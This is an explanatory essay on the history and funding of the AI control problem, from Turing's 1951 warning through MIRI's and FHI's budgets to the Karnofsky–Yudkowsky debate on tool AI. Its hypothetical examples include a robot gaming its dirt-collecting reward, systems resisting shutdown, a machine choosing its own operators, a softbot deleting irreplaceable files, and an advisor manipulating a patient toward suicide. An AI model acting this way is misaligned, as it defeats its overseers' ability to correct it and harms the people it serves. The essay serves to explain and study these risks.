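# Why the AI control problem went unsolved and almost unfunded before large donors arrived

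## The control problem and how spending on it is counted

The AI control problem is how to make an AI system that is more capable than its makers do what they intend, and how to keep it open to correction when it doesn't. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, gave the problem a chapter in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that far outperform people at intellectual work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) defined it more briefly as how to design AI systems "such that they do what their designers intend". He distinguished it from what he called the political problem, of getting the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good. The political problem would remain even if the control problem were solved, since a dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI against everyone else's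 interests.

Alignment, or making a system's goals match those its makers or users intend, is one part of the control problem. AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, but people who counted spending on it before 2018 mostly used the term for work on risks from very advanced systems.

In 2014 the organisations working explicitly on the control problem spent about $1.75 million in total. Any claim that the world neglected the problem relies heavily on that figure, which depends on what one counts as spending on the problem.

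### A goal followed to the letter

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to show what can go wrong, an example borrowed from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The robot's goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. So it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out, and cleans it up again.

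Suppose a floor holds 100 grams of dirt and a robot scores one point for each gram it collects. If it cleans once and stops, it scores 100. If it dumps the dirt and re-cleans the floor nine more times, it scores 1,000, and it can continue until its battery runs out. The robot is working properly. Its owner wanted a clean floor but asked it to collect dirt, and it can collect more by making the floor dirty again. Russell and colleagues propose defining the goal as a clean floor, so that dumping dirt gains the robot nothing.

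With a vacuum cleaner this is a nuisance, because the owner can switch the machine off and have someone rewrite the goal. The control problem arises when that remedy stops working. A robot collects no dirt while it is off, so a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a sufficiently capable one might find a way. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or shut it down without resistance.

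Bostrom's best-known illustration is the same story with a far more powerful machine: an AI that runs a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 write-up by a foundation that later became the field's largest donor, describes the danger as a system that very effectively pursues "the precise (but flawed) goal" its programmers gave it. Such a system may fully understand what its programmers meant, though people often take the story to be about a machine too stupid to understand its instructions.

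Bostrom sorted the possible answers into two groups, which Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) set out with his definitions in *Superintelligence Safety*. Capability control limits what a system can do. Its makers might confine it to a narrow channel to the outside world, restrict its cognitive abilities, install tripwires that shut it down when it does something dangerous, or place it in an environment that rewards good behaviour. Motivation selection shapes its goals. Its makers might write in rules or values directly, give it deliberately modest goals, specify a procedure for it to work out the right values, or start with a system whose motives are already decent and make it smarter. For the vacuum cleaner, removing the dump function would be capability control, and rewriting the goal would be motivation selection.

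Kaindl and Ferdigg come from requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing what a piece of software has to do. They thought the field's existing methods would most likely suffice for capability control as Bostrom described it. They expected motivation selection to be much harder, partly because an advanced system may form new goals while it runs. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had the compatible impression that machine learning researchers had got much further with systems that acquire knowledge than with systems that acquire appropriate goals.

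### Farquhar's count

Some donors choose among problems by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. A problem is neglected when it receives little money and work relative to its size. In February 2017 Seb Farquhar tried to quantify this for AI safety on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages people to give where their money does the most good. The estimates below come from the reprint of his post, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

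| Year | Technical research | of which at companies | Strategy research | Total, all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95m | $0 | $0.80m | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $2.35m | $0.70m | $0.93m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $4.66m | $1.60m | $1.50m | $6.56m |
| 2017 (forecast) | $5.66m | $2.10m | $2.14m | $10.5m |

Almost all of the 2014 work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy put each one's budget at about $1 million a year, so Farquhar's starting figure is at least roughly right. By 2016 he found more than 50 organisations with explicit programmes. Ethics, outreach and training in reasoning make up the rest of the totals. The 2017 forecast is less reliable than the other rows. Farquhar called it a very loose guess, and his breakdown by field adds up to only about $9.1 million. Most of the gap comes from a $1 million placeholder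 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which had not published its plans.

His method matters more than the exact figures. He included a project if it described itself as working on AI safety in this sense, or if people in the field pointed him to it. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share. He tried to count money in the year the work took place, regardless of when the grant was made. Companies publish no safety budgets, so he estimated from conversations how much time their individual researchers spent on the subject, and valued each full-time researcher at about $300,000, including overheads and computing.

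At $300,000 per researcher, the $1.6 million listed for companies in 2016 represents a little over five full-time researchers across all of industry. Even five may be too high, since most of Google DeepMind's safety researchers had joined at the very end of the year.

Farquhar himself pointed out that the $300,000 figure can also make measured spending on AI safety rise without any increase in research. If a researcher on a small nonprofit stipend moves to OpenAI and works the same hours on the same questions, her cost in his model rises roughly tenfold, say from $30,000 to $300,000. Measured spending then rises by $270,000. Five such moves would add $1.35 million, more than three quarters of what the entire field spent in 2014.

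This was a realistic worry, because several key researchers had left MIRI, FHI and similar places for DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar also allowed that a researcher might conceivably be worth ten times as much at DeepMind as elsewhere, in which case the higher spending would reflect a real difference in value. The distortion can account for at most $0.9 million of the $3.28 million rise in total spending between 2015 and 2016, because company spending rose by only that much. The biggest single addition was $1.22 million of technical research at universities, where Farquhar had counted none the year before. So the field did grow, though somewhat less than the totals suggest.

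### Does the count leave out most of the field?

Farquhar left out anyone who worked on relevant technical questions for other reasons. This excluded software verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and robust and adaptive control, the branch of engineering that keeps machines stable when their designers only partly understand the environment. It also excluded much of safe reinforcement learning, in which researchers train systems by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward while trying to stop them from doing damage on the way. He made these exclusions because the relevance of mainstream computer science is much harder to judge and its budgets are hard to find. He also left out policy work on near-term AI.

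In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that this kind of boundary misrepresents the subject. They searched two large indexes of published research, up to November 2023, for papers that combined an AI term with some form of "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following citations from 11 influential papers, then screened the 2,783 candidates down to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers in data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on corrigibility and on agents that seize control of their own reward, along with a few papers on human extinction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) describes the share that dealt explicitly with extinction as "a very small fraction".

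From this they conclude that AI safety continues the old engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. They see safe reinforcement learning, with its proofs about stability and constraints, as control theory applied to a new kind of machine. If they are right, Farquhar counted one community's spending and mistook it for spending on the whole subject.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field more broadly still. On their definition, a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on biased algorithms and privacy. They find no consensus on the field's boundaries, and they find that many researchers who would accept the broad definition if asked speak and act as if a narrower one were true. They care about this because a discipline's boundaries affect who reads whose work, whom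 governments consult, and who gets funded.

The problem with the broad count is that little of the extra work it includes concerned systems more capable than their makers. Kaindl and Ferdigg had good professional reason to claim the subject for existing software engineering, but they did not see how conventional software safety could help much with superintelligence. Conventional safety deals with hazards in a system's surroundings and with functions that fail, and in the vacuum cleaner example no function fails.

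Russell and colleagues were far more hopeful about borrowing from existing fields, but they also described the limits of those fields' tools. A verification theorem about a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Someone could correctly prove that the vacuum cleaner maximises the dirt it collects, and the floor would still be filthy because ψ is the wrong requirement. No proof can check ψ against what people want when nobody has written that down formally. Systems that rewrite themselves raise a further difficulty, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from using its own proofs, in the obvious way, to show that another system like itself can be trusted. Russell and colleagues also reported that researchers had done little work on how a machine's learned version of a human concept would hold up in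 radically new situations.

The older work can still be useful. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that a fix for self-driving cars would be a real contribution if it also held for much more powerful systems, but may be worse than nothing if it later failed, because it would give people a false sense of security. They treat which present methods will carry over as a research question in its own right.

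Kasirzadeh answers the complaint that present-day fixes cannot scale by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. I expect this to hold for many AI products. For the control problem, though, the argument assumes that engineers will be able to learn from their failures. Open Philanthropy doubted this in 2015 because the abilities of the AI systems involved might change too quickly for trial and error to manage. Whether or not the aircraft analogy holds, it concerns the future usefulness of the broader work and can't be used to count how many people were trying to solve the control problem in 2014.

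The 383 papers are also hard to use as a measure for that year. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the literature grew mainly from 2016 onward. As they acknowledge, their method also left out most preprints and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on the control problem appeared. A search for "robust" also finds many papers about noisy data rather than the control problem.

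Farquhar's series is therefore best read as a lower bound. It is a fair estimate of deliberate work on the control problem, but it leaves out an unknown amount of useful work by other people. The total would still be small even if he missed most of the relevant work. If the work he left out in 2014 was nine times as large as the work he counted, the total would be $17.5 million, less than the $27 million that the MIT Media Lab announced for a single new centre around the time he was writing.

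### Spending, commitments and pledges

Farquhar counted spending, the money people use in a given year. Most later figures measure commitments or pledges instead. A commitment is money a funder has formally granted, often for several years ahead, while a pledge is money someone has said they will give.

The difference shows up in the grants awarded in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million to fund researchers. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, because university bureaucracies take months to release money. His figures therefore count a $100,000 grant as $37,000 in 2016 and $31,000 in 2017, with the rest later. A list of commitments would show the full $100,000 in 2015.

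Money that passes through intermediaries can also be counted more than once. One research centre at FHI received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI, so the same dollars could be counted under the donor, the intermediary and the centre. Farquhar counted them once, under FHI, and warned that he might have missed other cases.

When funding grows quickly, commitments far exceed spending. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, reports commitments. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its AI safety work received $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. A billion dollars is nearly 600 times the $1.75 million of 2014. If grantees spent each grant evenly over three years, starting in the year of the award, they would spend about $506 million of the 2024, 2025 and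 2026 grants in 2026, roughly half of the $1 billion committed that year.

Lists that cover many funders tend to be even less precise. According to its notes, *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 compilation, calculates one grantmaker's annual figure by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on the grantmaker's website. Its figure for another funder comes from a job advertisement that mentions how much the funder plans to donate.

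## 1950 to 1999: warnings without a research programme

Farquhar's count starts in 2014, when the idea behind it was already more than sixty years old. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Over the next five decades, several eminent people repeated the warning and some improved on it, but almost nobody turned it into research.

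### Why not switch it off?

The early warnings differ most on how reliably people could switch a machine off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". He thought our species would feel greatly humbled even so, but he did not doubt that the switch would work. He proposed no research on control in either passage.

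Norbert Wiener was the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He described a bottle factory whose program maximises production. The owner could stop the machines at any time, but he might go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

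Wiener also concluded that if people can't step in before a fast machine has finished, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His most alarming example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. The vacuum cleaner in the previous section has the same problem, but there people have time to correct it. Wiener ended by urging scientists to use their full imagination in examining where the new techniques might lead, but he didn't suggest an experiment or method, or ask for money.

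The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, returned to the subject over more than twenty years. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

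That proviso leaves the control problem for the machine to solve. But people could rely on its advice only if it were already trying to help them, which is what they would want the advice to ensure. In 1982, Good similarly suggested that one might build the machine first and then ask it to settle the philosophical questions about ethics.

Good's 1965 paper set out a research programme for building an ultraintelligent machine. He opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. The section on such machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's fifty-odd pages, and most of the rest develops a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning. He had been just as hopeful three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and wanted a single machine, "properly 'motivated'",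 under United Nations control. He noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but he saw this as an obstacle to progress and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

By the end of the decade Good was more worried. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas (lukeprog 2012), reproduces Good's argument against relying on the power switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who didn't fear losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good wrote that people would therefore have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

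The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge took the argument further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. For each minute the captors spent thinking, the prisoner would have almost two years to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to release.

By 1993, the argument against relying on an off switch was more or less complete. Good was the only one of these four writers who had asked for an institution to work on the problem, and nobody founded one until thirty years after he asked.

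### What the money was for

AI research did have funders in these decades, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes what they paid for. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field. The US Air Force, through the think tank RAND, paid for most of the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an information processing office in 1962 and then supplied most American AI funding into the 1990s.

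J. C. R. Licklider, who ran that office, justified AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which help commanders follow events and control their forces. Project MAC, an ARPA-backed programme at MIT, spent about $770,000 of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. At the Stanford Research Institute, a new AI centre set out to develop automatons that could gather information in hostile environments, and built a robot called Shakey.

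In the 1960s, the obstacle to work on the control problem was a lack of researchers who wanted to do it, not pressure from military sponsors. ARPA's money for AI at Project MAC came with few specific objectives, and according to the National Research Council, the leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Someone at MIT or Stanford who wanted to study how to control intelligent machines would have had an unusually permissive sponsor. After the first decade or so of funding, DARPA tied its support more closely to military uses, which left less room for such research.

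### Two winters

Funders also lost faith in AI itself twice, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. In the best documented case, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field. He spent two months on it, and the council published his survey with replies from researchers (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

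Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step faces 100 possible two-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster would let the program look only three steps further. He found that programs overcame this when, and only when, their programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular task. He judged that work on practical automation and on modelling the brain had achieved something, though less than its practitioners had hoped. He was scathing about the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to join the two. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, replied that this middle area was basic research with its own clear aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

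Lighthill's view prevailed. A later overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in 1982 led to new money under the government's Alvey Programme.

Lighthill had heard about superhuman machines. He drew on the writings or comments of dozens of people, including Good, and respected scientists had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He saw such predictions as more of the inflated talk that had embarrassed the field. He also refused to base any present research decision on speculation about what might happen after the century ended. He was right to be sceptical about the twentieth century. But a funder who followed his rule could not have supported any work on controlling superhuman machines, since no level-headed person expected them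 before 2000.

The second winter came in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, which applied large collections of rules taken from human specialists, and special computers to run them. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the computers collapsed, and American defence funding for AI shrank. Both winters left researchers wary of grand claims about the future, and they stayed wary after funding recovered.

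### Programs too limited to disobey

Even a generous funder would have struggled to find an experiment to pay for. The best chess programs of 1972 looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula people had worked out by hand. As Lighthill put it, the intelligence was human and the computer contributed speed and reliability. When a program played badly, its programmer changed the formula. The most admired program of the period, by Terry Winograd at MIT, carried on a typed conversation about stacking blocks, but the blocks and the table existed only inside the computer.

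Wiener emphasised a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its own strategy after studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had completely effective control of it.

This was true of its strategy, but not of much else. The program could make only legal moves on a board, so it could not interfere with its power supply or its programmer. Its goal, winning at checkers, was also what its programmer wanted. A control failure is worth studying only if the program finds its own means to an end and some of those means damage something people care about. Few programs before the 1990s had a wide enough choice of actions for that.

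### Weld and Etzioni's call to arms

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, were building programs that did have that choice. Their "softbots", or software robots, carried out requests by issuing commands on real computers. In *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a softbot that was told to bring disk usage below 90% and did so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

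Weld and Etzioni took their title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids robots from injuring humans. They wanted a version precise enough for a planner, the part of an AI system that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They proposed two kinds of constraint.

The stricter one is called dont-disturb. To protect files that have no backup, a user writes:

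dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The condition holds as long as f is on a backup tape or still exists. In general, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every particular case of C, the following is true:

if C holds in the starting state W₀, then C holds in the state Wⱼ after step j

Suppose paper.tex exists and has no backup. The condition holds at the start because the file exists. Deleting it would leave neither the file nor a backup, so the condition would no longer hold and the plan would break the constraint. If the softbot copies the file to tape first, the condition still holds after the deletion, and the plan is allowed.

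The planner checks for this whenever it considers adding an action, and it has four possible responses to a threat:

- It can disavow the threat, if the supposedly harmful effect was already true at the start.
- It can confront it. If the harm occurs only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when it acts.
- It can evade it by adding a step that makes the action harmless, such as the backup.
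- Otherwise it refuses the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Each check takes little computation. The amount grows at most in proportion to the number of effects the action has multiplied by the number of basic conditions in the constraint, and the backup example has two such conditions. If no safe plan exists, the softbot must refuse the request, because dont-disturb overrides direct orders.

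The milder constraint, restore, applies to mess rather than danger. Under restore(compressed(f)), a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them but should compress them again before it finishes. If the constraint conflicts with the user's order, the order takes priority. The planner first finds a way to do the task and then adds as many clean-up steps as it can. Weld and Etzioni admitted that the planner may therefore choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another method would have left none.

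Even if the vacuum cleaner's owner writes dont-disturb(clean(x)) for every patch of floor x, the robot may clean a dirty patch, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again without breaking the rule. The formal definition protects only what was true at the start, and that patch was dirty. A restore constraint has the same gap. Weld and Etzioni had a good reason for using the starting state as the baseline. An agent that does nothing violates no dont-disturb constraint, so no set of these constraints can contradict itself. The owner could instead forbid dumping outright, much as they suggest forbidding an agent ever to handle a gun, but only if she foresaw the problem.

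The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that its actions have perfectly predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important open question. Others included how to stop an agent from wasting resources and whether it should protect people from their own mistakes. They were writing about office software and assumed that the planner's constraints would stay in place. A machine capable of removing its constraints would need a different safeguard. Still, they had a formal definition of harm, an algorithm, an analysis of the computation it required and a list of next steps, which is more than anyone else had offered in the forty years since Turing's talk.

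A few months before the call, Roger Clarke had discussed what Asimov's laws might mean for information technology in a two-part article for the magazine *IEEE Computer* (Clarke, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, 1993). Few people answered the call. The most direct reply, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms", appeared seven years later in the proceedings of a workshop on software agents (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001). Harmful side effects became a regular research topic only after machine-learning researchers took them up in 2016.

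### The position in 1999

By the end of the century the idea was familiar to a good number of prominent people. In a 1979 book of interviews and history, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had described how hard it would be to match a smarter machine's goals to human ones. In 1987 the science writer Mitchell Waldrop had suggested in *AI Magazine* that the field might need a theory and practice of machine ethics. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists both. Its entries from 1950 to 1999 are all publications or works of fiction, and the first organisation on it dates from July 2000. There was no specialist journal either. The liveliest discussion took place on the extropians mailing list, started in 1991 by enthusiasts for radical technology. Its early archives stayed private.

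No known grant before 2000 was dedicated to the control problem. Weld and Etzioni thanked a university research fund, the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, but did not say that any of the money was for safety. The timeline that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog runs to 1993 and lists only ideas and arguments, although he then headed the Singularity Institute and had good reason to look for predecessors. The timeline is not a catalogue of grants, so a small award may have gone unnoticed, but a standing programme would have been much harder to miss.

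## 2000 to 2014: two small organisations, a few private donors and their critics

The first organisation devoted to the control problem was originally set up to speed the arrival of superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists all three as founders but does not give the amount of the Atkinses' gift. The singularity in the name was the point at which machines would advance beyond human understanding, and Yudkowsky had published a plan for reaching it that January.

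The institute's official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for people. At first he assumed that a superintelligence would arrive at good morals by itself. Some time between 2000 and 2003 he concluded that it might not, which made friendliness a separate problem to solve. By 2005, when the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, its staff were giving talks at Stanford and elsewhere on AI as a threat to human survival.

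The institute still planned to build advanced AI itself, but to do so safely. In 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, as its director of research, and in 2008 it helped launch his OpenCog project. Donations for safety in those years therefore also funded some work on making AI more capable.

### The institute's accounts

*SIAI* (2011), the most useful guide to the early years, examines the institute's tax filings. It was written by a reader of Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong who was deciding whether to donate. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004 and about $165,000 a year later, after correction of an apparent filing error. Donations rose from 2006, when several rich people began to give. Fuller figures exist from 2009.

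| Year | Donations | Total revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not separately listed | $631,794 | $541,080 |
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |

The rows from 2010 onward come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the filings. The 2009 revenue is the gross receipts that the institute's chief operating officer reported in an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (notes in Karnofsky, 2011). The 2009 spending is that year's budget, which Karnofsky cited later.

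Donations from 2010 to 2014 totalled just under $5 million. Most of the other revenue in 2010 and 2011 came from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that the institute ran until 2012. Revenue was lower than donations in 2014 because the institute, by then called MIRI, lost $129,329 on assets it sold.

In 2013 MIRI spent well under half of what it took in. By the end of 2014 it had net assets of $2.19 million, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. It could have hired more people in 2014 than it did, though a careful nonprofit might well want a reserve of that size before promising anyone a salary.

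### Who gave

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the most important early donor. In the winter of 2005 to 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, a total of $323,000 from three people. Early in 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of this, between a third and a half.

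Thiel's reasons for donating are less clear. Karnofsky looked for a public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views and found none. From Thiel's talks at the Summit, Karnofsky got the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and he thought Thiel might be supporting the conference or ambitious technology more than the theory of Friendly AI.

According to the institute, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas. He couldn't find one and became a donor. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, he and Edwin Evans matched gifts up to $125,000. In a conversation published as GiveWell (2011), Tallinn told Karnofsky that he would like to see more tools for making advanced AI safer, such as automatic tripwires.

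*SIAI* reports a surprisingly heavy reliance on a few large donors rather than many small ones, although the base seemed to be widening by 2010. Much of the recruiting happened through Yudkowsky's writing, which included a long series of essays on rationality and, from 2010, a serial novel in which Harry Potter reasons like a scientist. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across the organisation through the novel.

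### How many researchers the money bought

In February 2011 the institute had four full-time employees, on salaries of about $226,000 in total. By its own account, none of them was mainly doing technical research at the time:

- Yudkowsky, on $80,000, was turning his essays into two popular books on rationality.
- Michael Vassar, the president, on $60,000, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition.
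- Amy Willey, on about $50,000, ran operations.
- Anna Salamon, on $36,000, was trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, together with Carl Shulman.

Two research fellows, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received room, board and $1,500 a month to prepare work for a conference on general AI. A rotating group of visiting fellows worked on models of friendliness and on why humans have not met aliens. The fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month.

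By 2014 the institute had turned to mathematics, but its staff was still tiny. After paying its two leaders, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, it had $253,532 left for all other salaries. That was enough for four people at about $63,000 each, and some of them had to do administrative work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser and two others were handling administration and workshops, and Yudkowsky still had to write down many of the open problems he wanted people to solve.

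The Future of Humanity Institute was a more conventional organisation. Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, inside a new school for research on the future that the computing author James Martin had endowed. Its 2013 budget of about £700,000, or roughly $1.1 million, would pay for ten researchers at £70,000 each, including overheads. But its researchers also studied human enhancement, other catastrophic risks and the ethics of the far future. The emphasis on AI risk was still recent in 2012, when Muehlhauser wrote that FHI had concentrated on it for nine months and planned to continue for at least another year.

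The field's $1.75 million in 2014 would have paid for fewer than six people at $300,000 each, the amount Farquhar assumed for company researchers.

### GiveWell takes a look

GiveWell was known for investigating charities in depth and recommending very few, mostly in global health. Its supporters kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell 2010), Karnofsky called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

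When Karnofsky interviewed its staff the next February, they told him they had no immediate plans for more money. A team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork. Karnofsky asked, in stockbrokers' terms, whether he should tell existing donors to hold or sell.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, where most of the institute's supporters would see it, in effect advising them to stop giving. He had shown Muehlhauser a draft first. Karnofsky still took the danger seriously, but he thought the institute's work would probably make no difference, and that any difference it did make would probably be for the worse.

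### A design nobody could test

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and written a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of a disaster at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AI on.

Karnofsky borrowed part of his reasoning from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had compared such a proof with proofs in cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure, and then someone finds a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly write down values that turn out to be terrible, or the AI might have the right values and a wrong picture of the world. He also argued that complex plans usually fail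 without feedback, and this plan allowed for none because there would be no second try after the first real test.

Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, largely agreed about the difficulty. The institute had spent much of its time showing people why their first ideas for a Friendly AI wouldn't work, and he listed ways to fail that Karnofsky had left out. He argued that the objection counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative. Without one, he said, it showed only that a theory of friendliness could reduce the risk without removing it, as the institute believed.

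Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that there might be safer approaches nobody had thought of yet and that future tools might make them possible. His objection was reasonable, since work that is useful for one approach may do harm if it draws people away from a better one. But he acknowledged that his 90% figure was an intuition, and even if it were correct, it would not show that studying the problem in advance makes things worse.

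### Advice or action

The alternative he had in mind was an AI that gives advice and never acts on it. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one for a person to follow or ignore. He called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both begin with the same step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D.

They differ in the next one:

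2. A tool shows the user A and its likely consequences. An agent carries out A.

On this account, a tool has no goal in the world and so no reason to deceive anyone. Most software could run this way, and Karnofsky thought very advanced AI probably could too. People could then use a superhuman tool to work out how to build a safe agent and to test proposals along the way. This would make the institute's earlier theorising obsolete. He was most bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on the possibility.

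Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) concentrates on the second step. Anyone can read a driving route, but a system might instead recommend a DNA sequence and predict that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. If the user asks why, the true answer may be a calculation that no human could check. The user could then take the recommendation on trust. If the designers instead require explanations that people understand, the system has to choose among explanations by predicting their effect on the reader, which means it is optimising something about a person.

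A commenter had given an example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that he will kill himself if he reads that he will certainly die of it soon. That would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the system gives him that answer.

This would not happen with Karnofsky's tool as he defined it, because that tool scores treatments and doesn't score its own sentences. The disagreement is about whether the display can stay that simple when the plan is too complicated for a person to follow. It obviously can for Google Maps. Yudkowsky had the better argument about systems much more capable than their users, though he showed only that tools have dangers of their own and did not claim they are as dangerous as agents.

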